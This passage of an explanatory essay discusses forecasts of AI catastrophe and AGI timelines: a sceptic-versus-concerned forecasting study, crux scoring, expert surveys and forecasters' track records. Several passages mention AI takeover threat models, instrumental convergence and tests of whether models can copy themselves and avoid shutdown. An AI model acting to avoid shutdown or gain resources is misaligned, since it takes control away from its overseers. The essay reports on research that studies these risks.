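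Even the small change in forecasts owed little to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, which happened after the release of the language model GPT-4 that spring. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and the last gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

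The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while their mean fell. With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, so we can learn very little from that rise.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The simplest was that the participants weren't capable enough or engaged enough, or hadn't understood each other. To check this, the organisers asked both groups at the end for the best arguments on each side.

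The concerned participants summarised the sceptics' views well. They knew the sceptics thought that extinction would require many unlikely things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could also explain the other side's case. They mentioned rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, companies' incentives to be careless, and *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off.

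By contrast, only 21 percent of the 111 AI experts surveyed in Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of instrumental convergence. Some AI experts may be unworried because they don't know the arguments, but that can't explain much about these 11 sceptics.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's list began with the claim that *survival* would require many things to go right. The sceptics left this claim out of their account of that group's case. Soares made the same point against Carlsmith, and it matters because it reverses the sceptics' leading argument. So the sceptics knew most of the individual reasons for worry, but may have paid less attention to the claim that catastrophe was the default.

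The organisers concluded that they had moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement. This seems fair. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, although three concerned participants were not, and some people on both sides still thought their opponents had misunderstood them or got facts wrong.

### How to score a crux

The next explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, finding out what happened should narrow their disagreement. The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts. They also asked for more careful forecasts on four questions, taking about an hour each. For each question, people gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the probability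 of catastrophe if the answer was no.

They scored each question by its *value of information*, which is how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability p is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. If c is the chance of a yes, and the answers yes and no would move the person to p₁ and p₀, then:

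value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and a 35 percent chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI gains that ability by then, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 percent. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 percent. Learning the answer would remove only about 2 percent of her uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, even though the question sounds important.

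The question that was most informative for each person removed a median of 5.3 percent of the uncertainty among concerned participants and 9.5 percent among sceptics. Several popular questions, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year until 2030, removed none for the median person in either group.

For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25 to 6 percent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. The sceptics cared more about whether the median superforecaster would raise their estimate of AI-caused extinction to 5 percent or higher.

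Each group treated its own side as the people worth listening to, much as Elga's Ann and Beth do. This may be reasonable if those people would change their minds only for good reasons, but it means an announcement that changes one group's views may not change the other's.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

A second score, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much the answer to a question should reduce two people's disagreement. In an ideal case, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 40 percent. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and less than 1 percent if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the explosion will happen, so in 2030 they should agree almost completely.

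The participants found nothing like this. Their best question was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. This was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

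Rosenberg and colleagues work through one typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gives a yes a probability of 15 percent and Yael 31.5 percent. Log-odds pooling combines these into about 22 percent. The expected gap after 2030 is then:

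0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

This is about one point less than the current gap. The reduction is 5.35 percent on the logarithmic scale the organisers used to measure disagreement.

The expected reduction in the gap is so small partly because Blake's forecast would hardly change whatever the answer is. Yael's would change more, but a yes would take it further from his. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does. If both had put the chance of a yes at 31.5 percent, the expected gap would have stayed at about 22.7 points.

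The same holds for other pairs. Nobody can rationally expect new evidence to lower her credence on average, because she should then have lowered it already. So two people who agree on how likely each answer to a question is can't expect learning the answer to narrow the gap between their credences in percentage points. A good crux therefore has to be a question whose answer people predict differently but would interpret in roughly the same way.

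The sceptics' low starting point also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone at 0.1 percent can't consistently believe there is more than a 10 percent chance of later moving above 1 percent, because that belief alone would justify a higher forecast today. The median sceptic said the METR finding would raise their forecast tenfold, to 1 percent, but saw only a 1 percent chance of that finding.

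Participants sometimes disagreed about whether a given outcome should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. When the organisers asked about world economic growth above 15 percent in any year before 2070, the median concerned participant gave it a 43 percent chance and the median sceptic 2 percent. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Growth that fast might mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, or that dangerous AI was close.

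The groups expected different things by 2030, but finding out who was right about any one of them would do little to settle their disagreement. Several surprises together might do more, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations. The wording of some questions may also have hidden better cruxes. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary complained that, for models built to run on specialised hardware, one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the rest and would take a team of human engineers to meet.

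### Where the groups agreed

The organisers found surprising agreement between the groups about the more distant future, which had been another possible explanation for their dispute. They defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88 percent.

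They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years. Very bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being.

| When the first such outcome occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

These are separate medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100 percent. Most of the disagreement is about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, with three sceptics saying never.

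The sceptics explained how powerful AI could exist for centuries without taking over. A few important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and companies might take a long time to adopt the technology. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent for the median concerned participant.

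Ruth could hear any of these reasons from the economist. The agreement about 2100 shouldn't reassure her much, because someone who expected powerful AI in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2075 could both give it about a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. The agreement about the next thousand years is even weaker evidence, because most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years, and many participants said they had little confidence in their long-range numbers.

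Some of the dispute also mattered less for action than one might expect from the forecasts. The median sceptic gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32 percent. Yet one sceptic thought that a 1 percent chance called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

### Different trust in long arguments

The remaining explanation was a difference in outlook that went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were very useful for forecasting and wanted to see AI do something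 dangerous first.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader asked whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on most subjects or only on AI. General trust in such arguments could be right or wrong, but if they trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The project studied only AI, so we can't tell from it which is true.

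Another reader defended the concerned group. Sceptics can point to history, because nobody has ever built an AI more capable than people at everything, or a cheap technology that could kill everyone. Anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain why the future will be different, and that takes theory. On this account, the concerned participants may use long arguments because they can't defend their conclusion without them, rather than because they especially like them.

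A third reader accepted this explanation but thought it did nothing to help the concerned side. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that if such an argument can't persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. The reader added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The superforecasters would have lost little by moving from 0.1 to 2 percent.

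The third reader is right that needing a theory doesn't make the theory reliable, but "extremely strong" is an overstatement. The organisers chose these sceptics because they had given low forecasts in a tournament where they had already heard some of the arguments, so the group excluded anyone those arguments had convinced in 2022. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters with a similar approach to evidence, so their refusals were far from independent. And someone who distrusts all long theoretical arguments will usually reject a sound one too.

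If Ruth used her earlier figures for a careful hearing, the result would lower her credence that the case for a high risk was sound from 70 to 34 percent. If she allowed for how the organisers chose the sceptics and for the sceptics' distrust of theory, she might give them a 70 percent chance of staying unmoved by a sound case and a 95 percent chance of staying unmoved by an unsound one. Her credence would then fall only to 63 percent. The right answer is probably between 34 and 63 percent, because the sceptics also gave specific objections, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

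The concerned participants also heard the sceptics' best case for eight weeks, and hardly any of them said it had changed their forecast. Anyone who puts a lot of weight on the sceptics' refusal to change their minds, but ignores the concerned participants' refusal, must think the superforecasters are better judges of the question.

Researchers in other fields don't always change their minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether adversarial collaborations had changed their own beliefs or their opponents'. About 34 percent reported some change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could run a study together and look at the result, but the people arguing about AI would have had to wait until 2100 for one.

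Open Philanthropy's role as funder is a reason for some caution, since it also pays for AI safety work and helped choose the participants and the reading. But a bias from that source would more likely have made the case for worry look persuasive, and that case persuaded almost nobody. The small sample is a bigger limitation. The organisers picked these 22 people for their strong disagreement, so the result can't show how a typical AI expert would respond. An article on the project appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

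### Later exchanges

More recent exchanges have been shorter and have mainly produced agreement on particular points, not new forecasts. Boeree's *Anti-debate: Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* describes one between Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects rapid progress, and Ball, who writes about AI policy. They first argued in the usual way about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Then each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own, and look for a solution that combined them. The exercise could show whether each understood the other, but it couldn't reveal whether either man's timeline had moved, because the question was about policy and the format didn't include forecasts before and after.

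Kokotajlo also took part in a written exchange. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Late in 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*.

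Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The *AI 2027* team accepted that such AI might not arrive this decade, and that AI would be a fairly normal technology until it did. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. The statement listed these shared positions but gave no revised probabilities.

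Both sides could accept all of this without changing their forecasts. But their agreement may be more useful than it looks, because it resembles the ideal crux. They roughly agree on what the arrival of such an AI would mean and disagree about how soon it will come. Unlike Blake and Yael, they can expect the next few years to settle much of their dispute.

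## Who counts as an expert on AI timelines, and how accurate have they been?

Ruth has to decide whether to believe *AI 2027* or its critics at Princeton before it's clear who is right, and she can't judge most of the technical questions herself. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests, and their track records.

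Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. A layperson who can't check an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse can still go outside on the day and see whether the sky darkens. Ruth can't yet do this for a forecast of AGI in 2050, so she has to look at how the same forecasters did on smaller questions.

### What the forecasters expect

AI Impacts, a research group, runs a large survey of machine learning researchers. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led all four rounds. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and the group published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The 1,580 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They put the date when machines could take over every *occupation*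 at 2098.

People at the laboratories expect advanced AI much sooner. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with only 39 percent of American adults. The median staff member also expected AI to do 95 percent of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report.

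The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecast in November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the announcement in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the team's forecasters now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research from people, would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

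*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets' central estimates are in the 2030s. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gives 2038 as his own median for transformative AI. By that he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

| Who | When they answered | What they forecast | Answer |
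|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2042 |
| Machine learning researchers | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | Even odds by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, assuming this happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
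| Prediction markets | Early 2026 | AGI, on various definitions | 2030s |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Anthropic's staff | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91 percent expect it by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI takes over AI research, assuming no deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |

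Single dates make these people look further apart than they are. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave 2030 as his median date for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after 2050. Ord's 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. Ruth could accept either man's distribution and still think the economist's date of 2050 quite possible.

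### One survey, two dates 56 years apart

The researchers' two dates make little sense together. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 56 years later. In the 2023 round the gap was 69 years, with tasks at 2047 and occupations at 2116.

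No researcher gave both answers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the surveyors put one question to some participants and the other question to the rest, so the group's answers were inconsistent even though each researcher's views may have been consistent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time employers need to adopt the technology. That can't be the whole explanation, because the question was when machines *could* take over every occupation, which might be long before employers let them. Portfolio reports that the surveyors don't know why the gap is so large.

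Forecasts can depend less on who is asked than on what they are asked. The AI Futures Project collected forecasts for 2025 from people who follow AI closely. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task as 2030. That is 12 years before the machine learning researchers' date for a similar milestone that also included physical tasks, but the researchers' own answers to two different questions were 56 years apart.

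Definitions can't explain every difference, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is easier to meet than doing every task more cheaply, because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. Yet the Institute's experts gave a later date, 2050 instead of 2042. They must have been more sceptical than the machine learning researchers, or have read their question very differently.

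AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing how widely individuals differ. This is better than quoting 2042 alone. But Ruth still can't tell which wording drew out what the researchers really believe, and many of them may have had no settled belief before someone asked.

### Does working on AI make someone an expert on its future?

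The survey's respondents had all published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Only about 10 percent of the people invited replied, though in the 2023 round most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. The survey probably includes too few of the people who build the most advanced systems, which is a bigger problem, because the leading laboratories now publish less at these conferences.

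These credentials show that someone can do machine learning research. There is no equivalent credential for predicting when AGI will arrive, which depends partly on investment, electricity supplies and regulation, subjects few of the respondents study. Superforecasters earned their title with accurate forecasts on many subjects, but they usually know less about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked specialists in AI forecasting and superforecasters how likely AI was to make six years' worth of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in two years. The median estimate was 20 percent among the specialists and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

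In general, the closer people are to the leading laboratories, the sooner they expect advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected more progress than the public did in 71 percent of its forecasts, according to Portfolio, but much less than the heads of the laboratories did. Either people close to the technology know something that others don't, or people who expect rapid progress are more likely to choose to work on AI.

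TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that the 1,334 staff who answered Anthropic's survey mostly agreed with the public about what AI could already do, but the two groups disagreed about how fast it would improve. About a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected it to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38 percent of the public. This is partial evidence that the staff's advantage was not mainly better information about existing systems, since that should have led them to rate those systems differently from the public.

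Anthropic's staff may know more than outsiders about how fast AI is improving, even if they don't know more about what it can do now, because they see successive versions of a model, including some the company hasn't released. So TecnoAndroid goes too far in concluding that inside knowledge can't explain the gap. Familiarity with AI also seems to explain part of it. Among Americans who regularly used AI at work, 56 percent expected it to manage at least seven of the eight tasks in the survey by 2030, compared with 28 percent of those who had never used it. But 96 percent of Anthropic's staff expected this, so working there is associated with much more optimism than using AI elsewhere.

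In a second survey in September, 44 percent of the public expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39 percent the month before, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

### What Field's survey found

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is more about the danger of AI than about timelines, but it gives useful evidence of what AI experts know outside their own specialities. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

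Field's abstract says 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that this is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. More respondents, 47 percent, had a good knowledge of the alignment problem in general.

People who knew the concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was weakly and negatively correlated (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

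Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't heard the arguments. If so, their lack of concern should count for less. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so learning the concepts may not have changed anyone's mind. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety. They probably worried about AI before they joined, then learned the vocabulary as part of their work.

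That small group could have produced most of the correlation. Field's averages imply that safety researchers scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else, on a five-point scale, when asked whether people overstate the risks. Suppose they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, and that these ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3. Even if knowledge and concern were completely unrelated within each group, the correlation for the whole sample would be:

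−(0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × 1.72) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

The two points and the 1.3 are guesses, because Field doesn't publish those figures in a usable form. He also ran an experiment in which he randomly gave participants one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, and five minutes of reading teaches people little about a field. Still, the experiment was the only part of the survey that could have shown knowledge causing concern, and it found no clear effect.

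Field's sample was also more sceptical about AGI than the AI laboratories are. Only 27 percent agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52 percent of researchers thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. Yet two thirds of those polled thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least some of them must expect the breakthrough soon.

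### Following an argument between specialists

Ruth can learn more from a forecaster who explains a date than from one who only gives it. Goldman thought a layperson who can't follow all of a technical argument can still notice whether each side answers the other's objections. She can rarely do this with surveys, because they mostly collect numbers. The specialist forecasters publish their reasoning, and in late 2026 they were arguing about whether AI had begun to speed up its own development.

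METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises its report. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that Anthropic's own AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. METR's report was the main reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecast to 2027.

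Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too much on tests with clear right answers. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI does much worse on ordinary research work, where the goals are vaguer. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

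OpenAI's own figures partly support both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed research tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that fails at more than half of such tasks is far from replacing a researcher, so Naam is right about the present level. But the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at those success rates had more than doubled in seven months, even in real work. Naam's point about 80 percent success may still hold, because a system can improve quickly on tasks it usually fails and still be too unreliable to work alone.

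Readers can see the figures on his side of the argument, an advantage Ruth can recognise without technical knowledge. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind METR's 80 percent from the public version of the report, and METR acknowledged that this leaves readers depending heavily on its judgement.

### Who gains from an early or a late date?

Anthropic sells AI, and investors value AI companies largely by what they expect future systems to do. Its staff therefore have a financial reason to believe that AI will improve quickly, and probably a social one too, since their colleagues believe it. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, extends this suspicion to people outside the laboratories. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he calls material like *AI 2027* practically marketing for companies that need to raise enormous sums.

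The AI Futures Project does have a financial connection to an AI company. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, team member Jonas Vollmer works for an investment firm that was an early investor in Anthropic. But the project now wants the whole industry to pause, which would be strange if its forecasts were meant to market AI. Its leader, Kokotajlo, also moved his dates later in November 2025, which brought him ridicule and didn't help anyone selling AI.

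People who expect AGI to take decades also have interests that may bias them. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on saying that current methods won't produce AGI, and changing his mind would damage it. A professor whose life's work is a rival method may be reluctant to believe that AI labs have made it unnecessary. Superforecasters owe their reputation to a way of thinking that favours gradual change. Researchers who warn about AI, by contrast, depend on donors who share their fears, and short timelines may help them make their work seem urgent.

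People on every side have interests at stake, so Ruth can't get far by dismissing everyone who has one. It's more useful to check whether a person's forecast ever moves in a direction that is inconvenient for them. Anthropic had promised to take demanding security measures if its AI made two years of progress possible in one, and in August it said its models hadn't reached that point. It then let METR check, and METR's estimate suggests that they may have. That result is awkward for the company given its safety commitments, although it also makes its product look impressive.

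### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament also included short-term questions about AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked what probability each group had given to the results that occurred on four questions. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

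| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on every question. If the four results were independent, Ruth could divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each one and multiply the four ratios, which gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all four results, and if she counts them as a single surprise, the factor is only about 3. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, most of which weren't about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.

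The heads of laboratories have tended to make the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists well-known public predictions, and by September 2026 only one of the five it counts as settled had come true, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The other four were all too early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site names no author and includes predictions because they attracted attention, so the 20 percent success rate doesn't measure how reliable these men usually are. Amodei also said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that prediction could still come true.

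Kokotajlo's record is better documented. In 2021 he published a description of how AI might develop up to 2026, and Scott Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, judges that it got nearly everything right. But Alexander notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy two or three years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and that a predicted wave of AI-written propaganda didn't appear. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he helped write *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's description also gave no probabilities that anyone could score.

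The collected forecasts for 2025 provide a cleaner test, because people recorded them in advance. They were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI.

The *AI 2027* forecast has been less steady. Its main scenario had AI passing the human level in mid-2027, although Kokotajlo's own median was already later. In November 2025 he said events seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's new model, published in December, put largely autonomous coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, partly because it allowed for shortages of electricity and chips, according to 一色 (2026) in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

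Less than a year later, the group's forecast had returned to 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that, if METR is right, AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in the original scenario. Kokotajlo had thought there was only about a 4 percent chance that progress would accelerate as it did. Other specialists were surprised too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had expected no substantial acceleration.

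Marcus was premature in November 2025 when he treated the later dates as proof that the scenario had always been a fantasy. Calling the scenario vindicated now would be just as premature. The forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds publicly and giving reasons. But if one year's evidence can push their date several years later and the next year's can bring it forward again, Ruth shouldn't be surprised if it moves again in 2027.

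Larger groups have also revised their dates. Machine learning researchers' date for AI being able to do every task went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and then 2042 in later ones. Ord notes that the average wait for AGI forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that people are reacting too slowly to the evidence, but the surveys have had only three such changes, and an older poll gave earlier dates than the 2016 survey did. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025), first written a decade earlier, found that experts saw even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The latest survey is back near that range, though it polled different people and used a different definition.

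### From two years to twenty

None of these records covers a forecast of AGI. The people who made forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but wrong about revenue and public attention, so accuracy on one question doesn't guarantee accuracy on another that seems closely related. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored its tournament, it also found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their forecasts of extinction risk.

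Suppose two specialists both correctly predicted that the length of task AI can complete would double every six months. It has now reached 10 hours. The first specialist expects this rate to continue. She thinks AI will be able to replace an accountant when it can complete tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work. That would take four more doublings, or two years. The second thinks an accountant's job draws on about ten years of experience, so AI will need to manage tasks of about 20,000 hours. He also expects progress to slow to one doubling every two years. That would take 11 doublings, or 22 years.

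The two forecasters have equally good records, but their dates are 20 years apart. A perfect score on the past two years can't help Ruth choose between them, because they disagree about how much ability the job requires and whether the trend will continue. The disagreement about the trend matters more here. If the forecaster with the later date accepted that doublings would keep taking six months, he would expect AI to replace accountants in five and a half years, even with his much higher standard.

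A bad record is easier to use. Someone who was repeatedly surprised by fast progress has reason to doubt the reasoning that predicted slow progress. If they used the same reasoning to reach 2050, Ruth can doubt that date too. The same goes for someone who keeps predicting breakthroughs that don't arrive.

Ruth can also ask the two specialists for shorter-term forecasts on which they should differ. If both are consistent, the first should expect AI to complete 160-hour tasks two years from now, and the second should expect it to complete only 20-hour tasks.

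## How much weight should your own view of AI timelines get?

Track records can't tell Ruth whether to believe a forecaster who says 2028 or one who says 2048, and she has to plan her career before their shorter-term forecasts come due. She needs a credence now, and she can get one by taking these steps in order:

1. Fix a definition and a date.
2. Write down an independent impression.
3. Choose the forecasters to compare it with, and note why.
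4. Estimate how large her errors are compared with theirs, and how far her sources overlap with theirs.
5. Pool the figures.
6. Change each choice in turn and see how far the result moves.

She settles on a weight before seeing the pooled figure because otherwise she could easily find reasons for whichever weight gave the answer she already favoured.

### The question and her own answer

Ruth would most like to know when software will do her own job. No panel has forecast that, so she would have to convert any forecast she used. She instead asks whether, by the end of 2030, a system will meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which limits the system's cost to five times that of human labour.

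She has already seen other people's dates, so she can't form her impression as if she hadn't. But she can rebuild it from the even chance that her argument is sound and the 25 percent fallback, neither of which depends on other people's forecasts. These give the same 60 percent as before, which she writes down with her reasons. She also writes down figures for 2035 and 2050, because a single date leaves out most of what she believes.

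### Choosing the panel

80,000 Hours compares five groups of forecasters, finds a serious weakness in each, and responds by giving some weight to every group.

*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, by a doctoral researcher, is more selective about whose views should count. The researcher is most willing to move towards someone with relevant expertise who has clearly considered the arguments against their own position. They give little weight to agreement between close associates, and more to points that experts concede to the other side.

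Ruth chooses three forecasts from the spring of 2026 that come from people with different outlooks:

- The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25 percent chance that this would happen by 2039. Ruth guesses that this implies about 6 percent by 2030. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 5 percent.
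- Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so she uses 20 percent.
- Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, so she uses 50 percent.

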